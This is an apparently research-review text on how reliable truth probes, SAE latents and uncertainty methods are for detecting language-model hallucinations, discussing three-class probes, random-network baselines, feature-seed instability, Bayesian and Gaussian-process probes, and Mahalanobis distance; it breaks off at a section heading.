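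For comparison, the researchers added conformal prediction to three two-class probes and counted a statement as "neither" unless its prediction set contained exactly one label. These probes often labeled statements about invented names true or false. A probe on the 13th layer of Llama-3-8B did so for most of the statements about invented cities. The researchers' score for two-class probes makes such errors likely because it depends only on the distance from the boundary between true and false. The probe can abstain only in a band around that boundary, so a statement about an invented name gets a definite label if it falls outside the band, however unusual the name is.

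This comparison favours the three-class probe because the two-class probes were trained and calibrated without invented names. A three-class SVM that reads only the last token is a fairer comparison. It performed about as well as sAwMIL on that token, so most of the gain on familiar data probably comes from having labelled examples of "neither". Learning from all the tokens helped more when the probe had to classify a whole statement without a specified token to read, where sAwMIL did better than the SVM in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. sAwMIL also transferred better to new datasets.

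Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood as opposites. If the directions of the is-true and is-false probes were opposites, their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they span, would be 1. For sAwMIL it was 1.93. But the is-true probe has to separate true statements from invented ones as well as from false ones, which tilts its direction. If the averages of the three classes formed an equilateral triangle, the directions would be 120 degrees apart and, by the usual definition, their effective rank would also be about 1.93. The result is therefore good evidence that "neither" statements lie off the line between true and false ones, but much weaker evidence that truth and falsehood are not opposites.

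### Missing knowledge or odd spelling?

What the is-neither probe detects depends on its training examples. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad could not check which facts the models had been trained on, so they used invented names that almost certainly appear in no training data. They generated the names with a Markov chain, which builds a word by choosing each group of letters according to how often it follows the previous group in real names. Names such as Staakess are new to the models, but they may also look odd, so the probe could just be detecting unusual combinations of tokens. This would be easy for it to learn because its positive examples come from the end of each statement, where the invented name is.

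The filtering may have made the invented names easier to tell from real ones by spelling alone. Of 500 invented city names, the researchers removed any listed in a geographical database, and then any within one or two letters of a city they found by web search. This left 219 and removed many of the names that looked most like real ones. For medicines, they kept a real name only if SciSpaCy, a tool for analysing biomedical text, recognised it as a chemical, and an invented name only if SciSpaCy did not. SciSpaCy can therefore separate the real medicines from the invented ones without access to the language model. Spelling could also explain the good transfer between datasets, because the same method produced the invented names in all three.

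*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a control. It compared familiar fictional names, such as Bikini Bottom, with invented names, including one set generated to match the fictional names' letter pairs. The study gave 21 models a list of 100 fictional or invented statements, followed by a true statement to judge. On city locations, models typically withdrew their earlier "true" verdict for 27% of the statements after a fictional list and 53% after an invented list with matching letter pairs.

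This suggests that familiarity matters beyond letter pairs, though names with matching pairs can still differ in longer patterns or in how the model splits them into tokens. The experiment measured how stable the models' judgements of true statements were, and did not test whether the is-neither probe responds to spelling. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate familiarity from other factors. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such invented statements as deliberately unfamiliar claims, not as a direct test of absence from the training data.

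A better test would use claims written in ordinary words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) mentions the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars, which no model can have good reason to accept or reject. A probe that detects missing knowledge should label this claim "neither", but a probe that detects odd spelling should not. Claims about real places or people that appeared only after a model's training would serve a similar purpose, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest such data for future work.

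The labels for real names cause a different problem, because a true statement about an obscure medicine is labelled "true" even if the model has no information about it. The probe therefore learns to call some unknown claims "true" and others "neither", depending on whether the name is real. The researchers criticise earlier probes for this same mismatch between labels and knowledge. The conformal guarantee does not remove this mismatch, because it applies only to the dataset's labels.

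### When does a probe's output count as a belief?

Even a probe that sorts statements correctly may not reveal what a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

A probe is accurate if its verdicts are mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. Accuracy is not enough, because in any usable dataset truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. For example, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the statements were negated, even with some negated sentences in the training data. sAwMIL does well on accuracy, at least for statements of the kind it was trained on, which include simple negations.

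Coherence requires a probe to give consistent verdicts on related statements. The probe should give the same answer for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad do not include coherence among their own criteria and leave logical combinations to future work.

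Degrees of belief should also roughly obey the laws of probability, which is hard to reconcile with giving little support to both a statement and its negation. One way to resolve this is to treat belief and evidence as separate quantities. A model could believe the claim about the stars to degree 0.5 and have almost no evidence either way. The is-neither probe would then measure the lack of evidence rather than a degree of belief.

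Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If it does, researchers can apply the probe to questions whose answers nobody has checked. The transfer scores of 0.62 to 0.90 partly support uniformity, but only for short statements built from similar templates.

A model uses a representation if it relies on that representation to produce its output. To test this, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took the beginning of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and moved the hidden state of its last token forwards or backwards along the is-true direction. They compared the effect on the correct continuation with the effect on random tokens of the same length. If the log-probability of "Latvia" is 0.8 higher after the forward move than after the backward one, and that of the random tokens is 0.3 higher, the effect specific to the correct answer is 0.5.

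At the higher of two steering strengths, this effect was statistically significant in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset for sAwMIL, compared with 40 for a two-class probe from *Truth is Universal* and 24 for a simple difference between the averages of true and false statements. The average effect was about the same for sAwMIL and the two-class probe (0.44 and 0.41 in standardised units), so steering gives little reason to prefer three classes. Both the counts and the averages ignore the sign of the effect, so they show that the direction influences the correct answer in particular, but not that moving towards "true" makes that answer more likely.

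The researchers did not steer along the is-neither direction, so it is unknown whether the models use it. One test would be to add that direction while a chat model answers questions about well-known cities. If the model began to output answers such as "I don't know", as Gemma did when Ferrando and colleagues activated the unknown-entity latent, the direction would probably represent more than odd spelling.

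## How uncertain are the explanations themselves?

Ferrando and colleagues describe a latent as firing on names the model does not recognise. This description is an estimate based on a finite sample of names, one set of trained SAEs and one rule for ranking latents. Other choices might have led to a different latent, or to a different description of the same one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat every explanation of a neural network as an estimate and report its uncertainty.

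The title refers to a neuroscience experiment from 2009. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The random network processed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. At each layer, the analysis averaged the hidden states over each sentence, extracted the main directions of variation and correlated each direction with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at the 0.05 level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

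The correlations are no longer statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, as the paper reports. The probe probably succeeds instead because even a random network gives different words different vectors, so the average vector for a sentence carries information about which words it contains. Words such as "wonderful" and "dreadful" are enough to predict the sentiment of many reviews.

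### Four failure modes in one latent

The paper treats an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, and scores it by its average error:

L(e) = E[ D(true answer to q, answer to q according to e) ]

The average is over the questions q the researcher cares about, and D measures the size of each error. For the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B, q might be whether the latent fires on a given name, with D equal to 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Assuming that all 283 songs released after the model's training were unknown to it, a latent that fires on every unrecognised name should fire on all of them. This latent fired on 53%, so L is about 0.47 on these songs.

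Explanations may contain estimation error, which comes from finite data and arbitrary choices in the analysis. If the songs are a random sample of new songs, the 95% interval around 53% runs from about 47% to 59%. The search for the latent adds to the error, because the highest score among many thousands of latents is probably partly due to luck. Researchers should therefore measure that score again on names not used in the search.

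Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Recognition may be a matter of degree, or it may depend on several latents together. In either case, no rule about one latent being on or off will predict the model's behaviour well, and testing more songs will measure the misfit more precisely without reducing it.

A measure can also fail to test the claim it is used to support. The separation score only compares successful with failed recall, so even a perfect score would not be evidence that a name was missing from the training data.

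The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest problem. It arises when incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. A minimal example in the paper carries over to refusals. Let X be 1 for an unfamiliar name and 0 for a familiar one. Two latents, A and B, both copy X, and the model refuses to answer if either is active:

A = X, B = X, refusal = A or B

An explanation that mentions only latent A predicts every refusal correctly, and so does one that mentions only latent B. The two are equally simple, so simplicity is no basis for choosing between them. A researcher who switches off A sees no change and may wrongly conclude that A has no effect. But forcing either latent on for a familiar name causes a refusal, which rules out both single-latent explanations and leaves only one that includes both A and B.

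In a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. When Ferrando and colleagues deleted the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply but did not stop. The direction therefore affects refusal, but another mechanism may have produced the remaining refusals.

### Comparing with a random network

To guard against dead salmons, the paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

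p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random copies. Sentiment probes on 1,000 review sentences did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Part-of-speech probes passed only at the middle layers. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small open model Pythia-160M. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the last layers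 of the trained model scored clearly above the random copies.

If a probe fails the test, its score is poor evidence that the trained network has computed anything beyond what the words already supply, though the network may still contain the information. If the random copy keeps the trained embeddings, the test measures only what the later layers add.

The same test would work for a hallucination probe, using labels from the trained model's answers but hidden states from a random copy. Suppose the probe scores 0.76 on the trained model and 0.70 on random copies, because the wording of a question partly reveals how hard it is. The probe could still be useful for finding errors, but most of its success would come from the text. Only the remaining 0.06 could support the claim that it reads the model's own knowledge.

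### Do SAE latents reflect what a model has learned?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of comparison to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. As a further control, they gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, which destroys any stable link between words and activations.

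Llama 3.1 70B scored each latent by describing the texts on which the latent fires, then using that description to judge whether marks in other texts picked out the right tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the AUROCs of these judgements overlapped for the trained and randomised versions, while the control was near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version stood out more from the randomised versions. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for trained and randomised networks.

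Latents from random networks tended to fire on only one or a few distinct tokens, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. A latent that fires only on "Tuesday" is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that high average description scores are not evidence that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. The evidence for the entity latents is stronger than a plausible description, because steering along them changes how often the model refuses.

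#### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE's dictionary also depends on the random seed used to start its training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using identical data in the same order but different seeds. Each SAE had 32,768 latents. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize average cosine similarity. They did this once using encoder vectors, which determine when a latent fires, and once using decoder vectors, the directions latents add to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

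Only 42% of latents were shared between the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) compared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. An older design that penalises the total activity of the latents was more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active.

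Unshared latents often look meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.10 and fired on short strings of characters inside longer words.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent had a close match in the other SAEs. The average was about 75%, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model, dictionary size and matching rule all differed. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's next-token predictions, even when the researchers removed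 four times as many of them as stable ones.

The unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. Two SAEs can divide one region differently, much as two sets of axes can describe the same plane. To test whether the unknown-entity latent is reliable, one could repeat the search in several independently trained SAEs. The finding would be stable if a similar direction ranked first each time. If the top latents differed but lay in the same region, the model might still encode unfamiliarity, but no single latent could accurately be called the unknown-entity latent.

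Published SAEs do not always allow this check. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the team's collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Similar latents in neighbouring layers are therefore not independent confirmation.

#### What reconstruction error leaves out

Researchers often judge an SAE by how closely its output ĥ matches the original hidden state h. Let e be the difference, h − ĥ. The logit of a linear hallucination probe then splits into two parts:

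w · h + b = (w · ĥ + b) + w · e

Training an SAE keeps e short on average, but it does not depend on the probe's weights w. A short e can still change the probe's output substantially if it lies along w. Lee and colleagues found that the mean shift between factual and hallucinated answers accounted for less than 3% of the variance in the hidden states, so an SAE could in principle explain 97% of the variance and lose that shift completely.

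This may or may not hold for existing SAEs, and one could test it by training the same probe separately on ĥ and on e. If the probe on e detected errors well, the dictionary would be leaving out information that matters for detection. A low reconstruction error also does not guarantee that the description of any one latent is right.

#### Probes on latents and plain probes

If SAE latents were close to the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on a few of them should need less data and transfer better than one trained on thousands of raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 binary classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the results bear on hallucination only indirectly.

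For each SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression on those latents. They compared these probes with five methods that use raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression. To avoid choosing methods by their test results, they chose the best method for each dataset on validation data, then measured its AUROC on test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without.

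With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. Including them did not improve average performance when training data were scarce or when one class was rare. On mislabelled data, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

The researchers also changed the test inputs in eight datasets, for instance by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often transferred worse than logistic regression on raw activations. One suspected cause was latents that reflected accidents of the training data. When another language model ranked eight latents by relevance and the researchers kept only the top-ranked one, AUROC rose by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the affected datasets. Readable latents can therefore help a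 person find a flaw in a probe, but on this evidence they do not make the probe generalize better to unfamiliar inputs.

### Intervals on feature attributions

LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, estimate how much each input feature contributed to a classifier's output. They create many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words, record the classifier's output for each copy, and fit a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the features' importance scores. Repeated runs can give different scores because each run uses a different random sample of copies.

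Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, turn the scores into distributions. In their versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, the output f for an altered copy z is

f(z) = φ · z + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

φ holds the importance scores, and ε is the error of the linear model. The weight π(z) controls how much each copy counts. In BayesLIME it is larger for copies close to the original input, while in BayesSHAP it comes from a formula in game theory. With a broad prior, Bayes' rule gives a distribution over φ and σ². The centre of the distribution for φ is the score that ordinary LIME or SHAP would report with the same weights. Its spread gives a range that contains the score with 95% probability if the model is right.

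In an example from COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, LIME gave contradictory scores when it used 100 altered copies of the input and when it used 2,000. With 100 copies, the BayesLIME intervals overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000, the intervals were narrow, and "Female" was clearly the most important feature. The width of an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so halving the width takes about four times as many copies.

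Slack and colleagues prove that with unlimited copies the interval around φ shrinks to zero, while the uncertainty in ε converges to the bias of the linear model. Suppose a hallucination detector outputs 0.9 when a prompt contains exactly one of two words and 0.1 when it contains both or neither. If all four combinations count equally, the best linear model with a constant term predicts 0.5 every time and gives both words an importance of zero, even though adding or deleting either word always changes the output by 0.8. More copies narrow the interval around zero, but the linear model is still off by 0.4 on every copy.

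The two uncertainties should therefore be reported separately, and BayesLIME estimates both. A narrow interval around φ with a large error term means that the method has precisely estimated the coefficients of a surrogate model that describes the detector poorly. Neither quantity indicates how much the scores would change if the detector were retrained on other labelled answers, or whether the detector is right that an answer is false.

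### A difference whose interval includes zero

Comparisons between detectors are estimates too. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) reports one with unusual care, although its probe predicts sensitivity to irrelevant details instead of hallucination. Its physics problems come in families of four versions that differ only in a detail that doesn't affect the answer, such as the floor area of a laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. Symbolic mathematics software verified that the answer stayed the same. A family counted as sensitive if changing the detail lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, which divides the probability by about 1.65 or more. A model can be sensitive in this sense and still answer every version correctly.

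On 135 families, each made up of four nearly identical versions of a problem, a linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier that used only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities reached 0.727. To find out how much the difference of 0.033 depended on the choice of problems, Mishra and colleagues resampled the families 10,000 times with replacement and scored both predictors on each sample. Using the same families for both cancels much of the variation in sample difficulty. Resampling whole families matters because versions of the same problem are not independent evidence.

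The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so the data are compatible with the probe being clearly better than the entropy classifier or somewhat worse. The paper's phrase "on par" is a little strong, because the data do not show that the two are equally good. If the true difference is 0.033 and the interval narrows with the square root of the sample size, excluding zero would take about 1,400 families.

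Mishra and colleagues also report that 0.760 is the best result among 28 layers and that the interval around it does not account for this selection. When they held out entire areas of physics, the AUROC was 0.750, but this was statistically indistinguishable from the result with shuffled labels (p = 0.368), so they do not claim that the probe works in new areas.

### Is it enough for an explanation to be useful?

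A pragmatist can reply that an explanation only needs to help with a task, not identify the one true mechanism. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard SAEs as a useful way of dividing up activation space, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. If a latent reliably flags wrong answers, an engineer can keep using that SAE whether or not another seed would have produced the same latent.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely shares this pragmatism, but points out that usefulness must also be estimated, with a suitable baseline and an interval. The probe on the random BERT was somewhat useful for classifying film reviews, even though the network had learned nothing about sentiment. When SAE probes were tested for usefulness on ordinary classification tasks, plain probes did at least as well.

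Good benchmark results also don't show how a detector will behave elsewhere. Suppose a latent flags errors well on a test set where everyone the model fails to recognise has an unusual name. The latent may respond to failed recall or to rare spellings, and the results fit both explanations equally well. If it responds to rare spellings, a user who thinks it detects failed recall will trust it to flag errors about an obscure person called Anna Smith, and it will miss them.

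The choice of explanation also affects how to respond to a warning, because a fact missing from the training data and a failure of recall need different fixes. A benchmark that only counts the errors a detector catches gives the same score in both cases.

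## Which methods measure how little evidence a detector has?

A Bayesian linear probe learns a probability distribution over its weights, rather than the single set of weights that an ordinary linear probe learns. It starts from a prior, usually a Gaussian that gives each weight a mean of zero and a variance of σ₀², and updates it on the labelled answers. The resulting posterior gives higher probability to weights that fit the labels.

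### A distribution over the probe's weights

The posterior for logistic regression has no exact formula, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian. The mean μ is the set of weights that ordinary penalised training would find. The covariance matrix Σ comes from

Σ⁻¹ = I/σ₀² + sum over i of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) hᵢhᵢᵀ

where hᵢ is the hidden state of training answer i, pᵢ is the probe's score for it, and I is the identity matrix. If we treat the constant b as known, the logit of a new state h has a mean and a variance:

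m = μ · h + b

s² = hᵀΣh

The variance is large in directions that the training data did not cover. Suppose σ₀² is 1 and the probe has 400 training answers, each with p(1 − p) = 0.2. If every training state has a component of 1 or −1 along some direction, the data add 400 × 0.2 = 80 to the prior precision of 1, and the variance of the weight in that direction falls to 1/81, about 0.012. If no training state has a component along a second direction, the variance there stays at 1. If the state for a Portuguese question about parking permits has a component of 5 along the second direction, that direction alone adds 5² × 1 = 25 to the variance of the logit.

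To obtain a single probability, one averages the sigmoid over all the plausible logits. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a standard approximation:

p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

For a mean logit of 4, the probability of error is 0.982 when s² = 0, the same as for an ordinary probe. When s² = 25, the square root is about 3.29, so the logit shrinks to 1.22 and the probability falls to about 0.77.

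The probability alone does not show this, because a logit of 1.22 with no variance also gives 0.77. In that case the probe has good evidence that about 77% of such answers are wrong. In the Portuguese case, 95% of the plausible logits lie between −5.8 and 13.8, so the probability of error could be anything from 0.003 to almost 1. If m is 0, the formula gives 0.5 whatever the variance. A Bayesian probe therefore has to report s² beside the probability, or it loses most of the benefit of keeping the other weights.

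Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a distribution over just the last layer's weights is enough to keep confidence from reaching 1 far from the data. If we multiply the Portuguese state by an ever larger number, ignoring b, then m and s grow in proportion and the probability levels off at about 0.78, whereas the logit of an ordinary probe would grow without limit. But along the well-covered direction, with a variance of 0.012 and an average weight of 1, the probability levels off above 0.999999. The variance measures uncertainty about the weights on the assumption that the relationship is linear everywhere, and does not include uncertainty about that assumption.

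### Gaussian process probes

Wang and colleagues developed a Bayesian probe that measures evidence and fuzziness separately. It uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel determines how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together, and so how much evidence a label at one input provides about the other. The method has three steps.

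1. Set the prior. For an activation a, let g(a) be the probability that its label is positive. Before any data, g(a) follows a Beta(ε, ε) distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. With ε below 1, most of the distribution lies near 0 and 1, which suits concepts with clear boundaries. With ε = 1 it is flat, and with larger values it peaks at 0.5.
2. Add the labels. A positive label changes the distribution at that activation to Beta(ε + r, ε), and a negative one changes it to Beta(ε, ε + r), where r is the weight of one observation. Wang and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and r = 5 in their validation tests. One positive label then moves the mean from 0.5 to 5.1/5.2, or 0.98.
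3. Spread the evidence to other activations. The method approximates the Beta distributions with two Gaussian processes, f₁ and f₂, and sets g(a) = sigmoid(f₁(a) − f₂(a)). This allows an exact update after each label.

The kernel in the third step is

k(a, a′) = v cos θ, with v = log(1/ε + 1)

where θ is the angle between the two activations after each has received an extra coordinate of 1. An activation at a small angle to a labelled one inherits most of its evidence, and one at right angles stays close to the prior.

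With this kernel, the method is a Bayesian linear probe on activations rescaled to a common length. Rescaling prevents the extreme scores that an ordinary probe gives to very long activations, but the probe can then hardly detect an activation that is unusual only in its length.

#### Evidence and fuzziness

The probe outputs three numbers for each activation:

- The judged probability is the average of g(a).
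- Episteme is the negative entropy of the distribution of g(a). It is high when the distribution is narrow, which normally means that the probe has plenty of evidence.
- Alea is the average entropy of the label given g(a). It is the aleatoric term of the standard decomposition, here in natural-log units, with a maximum of 0.69.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with olives. In an older psychology experiment, about 60% of people said that an olive is a fruit, so the concept itself is fuzzy. Now imagine someone who sees an olive in a martini glass and learns that it is a "blicket", a made-up word. They may be unsure whether an olive on a tree is also a blicket, but only because they have seen one example. The probe gave these results:

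| Concept | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Blicket | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The fruit result is close to the human figure, and its high episteme indicates that more examples would change it little. The probe gives the blicket 91% with an episteme of only 0.49. This is awkward because, in the same paper, Wang and colleagues call it irrational for a probe to give probabilities near 0 or 1 when episteme is low, and write that the judged probability should then be closer to 0.5.

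The likely reason is that all the evidence supports the same label. In another example, after being given one picture of a rabbit with a positive label, the probe gave a second rabbit a probability of 0.96. After one picture of a dog with a negative label was added, the probability fell to 0.6. A hallucination probe trained on a handful of labelled errors could likewise give a new answer a probability of 0.91 simply because its training examples include no correct answer nearby. The user could tell only from the low episteme that this score rests on little evidence.

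In this example, the mutual information (the entropy of the judged probability minus alea) is about 0.05 for fruit and 0.08 for blicket. It barely separates the two cases, whereas episteme differs by a factor of almost five. But episteme depends on the prior as well as the data. A prior concentrated near 0 and 1 is already narrow, so episteme can be fairly high before the probe has any data.

#### Tests on images

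Wang and colleagues first tested the probe on small networks trained on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. It detected concepts such as warm and cool colours about as well as ordinary linear probes, sometimes from as few as ten labelled examples. They then made the concepts fuzzy by randomly changing positive labels to negative, so that the true probability of a positive label was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The probe's probability estimates tracked these values better than those of an ensemble of 100 linear probes, at every number of examples tested.

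When the true probability was 0.5, the ensemble gave extreme probabilities once it had eight or more examples. This may be because a linear probe with many more weights than examples can fit random labels perfectly. The Gaussian process probe's predictions centred on 0.5 when its episteme was high.

To test whether the probe could detect unfamiliar inputs, they showed it ordinary images and images of random noise. They used the variance of f₁ − f₂ as the score instead of episteme because it takes less compute, and found that it also worked well in practice whether the prior was strong or weak. On both the shape pictures and ImageNet photographs, the probe performed about as well as the best established method in each test. Random noise is an easy case, though, because it looks nothing like a photograph, whereas a Portuguese question about permits has a good deal in common with an English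 question about history.

All of these tests used image models, except one that used a model trained on images and captions. No published test appears to have applied Gaussian process probes to language models' hallucinations. The method needs only activations and labels, so such a test is possible in principle.

### Ensembles of probes

An ensemble is a simpler way to keep several sets of weights. The bootstrap version trains each probe on a new set of examples, sampled with replacement from the original training set. When the probes disagree on an input, the training data don't determine the answer.

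This works poorly in directions that the training data do not cover. A penalty on large weights pulls the weight in such a direction to exactly zero, whichever examples the bootstrap draws. A hundred probes will then ignore the Portuguese question's component of 5 and may give the question nearly the same score, although the Bayesian probe has its largest variance there. One remedy is to pull each probe's weights towards its own random starting point instead of towards zero, so that the probes differ in directions that the data do not constrain.

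Ensembles can also vary the language model instead of the probe. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a posterior over billions of parameters is impractical, so researchers use substitutes such as ensembles of low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) instead samples answers from models slightly perturbed around their trained parameters. Disagreement among such models concerns what the language model has learned, so it can be low on an input unlike the detector's training data.

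### Distance from the training data

Density methods leave the probe's weights aside and ask how unusual an activation is. The most common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (h − c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − c)

where c is the average hidden state of the training data and C is the covariance matrix of those states. The formula measures distance in units of the data's own spread. If the training states have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.5 along another, a shift of 5 adds 0.25 to D² along the first and 100 along the second.

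*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) fits this score without any labels. The owner of a hallucination detector could likewise compute it from questions alone. For a state of 4,096 numbers, C has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate from a few hundred answers. The paper stabilises C by adding a constant to its diagonal. Another method in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) first reduces the states to fewer dimensions.

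The benchmark also defines a relative distance, which subtracts the distance to a large body of general text:

D²_relative = D² − D²_background

Some inputs, such as those with long strings of numbers, are far from any ordinary text. Subtracting the second distance corrects for this, so the result better reflects how much an input differs from the detector's training data specifically.

#### How distance differs from a probe's variance

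Mahalanobis distance is closely related to the variance of a Bayesian probe. If the prior is broad, the training states average zero and p(1 − p) is roughly constant at q, then with n training answers

s² ≈ D² / (nq)

Suppose we reduce the hidden states to 100 numbers, so that familiar inputs have an average D² of about 100, and the Portuguese question has a D² of 2,000. With 400 training answers and q = 0.2, the question's s² is about 25. With 40,000 answers of the same kind, s² falls to 0.25, although the question is just as unlike the training answers as before.

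The smaller variance is right if one set of weights holds for every input, because more English trivia then reduces uncertainty about the weights for Portuguese too. If the relationship between activations and errors differs in Portuguese, the variance is too low. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem with a Gaussian process approximated by a linear model on a fixed number of features. The model's uncertainty in a region without data was large after 1,000 training points and almost vanished after a million. D² avoids this problem, but it doesn't estimate how wrong the detector's score might be.

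#### Results with language models

Density scores worked well for text classifiers. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these scores also find errors in text generated by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using eleven datasets. The paper reports the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if withholding the highest-scoring answers first works no better than withholding answers at random, and 1 if the score puts the answers in the best possible order.

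Averaging the hidden states over an answer and computing one distance gave a ratio close to zero or negative on most datasets. Computing a distance for each token and then averaging the distances worked better on nearly all of them. Fitting c and C only on tokens from correct answers also helped, raising the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets.

Vazhentsev and colleagues then trained a linear regression to combine the distances from all layers with the probability of the answer. A hybrid version combined the probability with the output of a regression on the distances alone. The table gives ratios for Llama when the training data included the test dataset's own training questions and when all the training data came from other datasets.

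| Score | TruthfulQA, included | TruthfulQA, left out | MMLU, included | MMLU, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.112 | 0.009 | 0.481 | −0.097 |
| Regression on distances and probability | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.816 | 0.681 |
| Hybrid of distances and probability | 0.308 | 0.283 | 0.609 | 0.770 |

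The hybrid had the best average rank on the five datasets in the second test, and the plain probability came second. Part of the hybrid's stability probably comes from the probability, which requires no training. But the hybrid did much better than the probability alone on MMLU, so the distances also helped, even though the training data contained no multiple-choice questions. Density features help less on familiar data. Srey and colleagues included the supervised distance score among their 19 features and found that simpler features, which need no fitted density, were hard to outperform.

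These experiments use distance to predict errors, not to measure familiarity. If we fit the Gaussian only on correct answers, a large distance may mean that the answer is wrong or that the question is unlike the training questions. A familiarity score should separate these two cases, so we should fit it on all the training states, right or wrong, even though that version predicted errors less well. The natural test is to check whether a detector's score becomes less reliable as the distance grows. The closest result is from Yax and colleagues, whose predictors tracked accuracy less closely, relative to consistency, on questions farther from the training questions.

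### What did a Bayesian probe add on language models?

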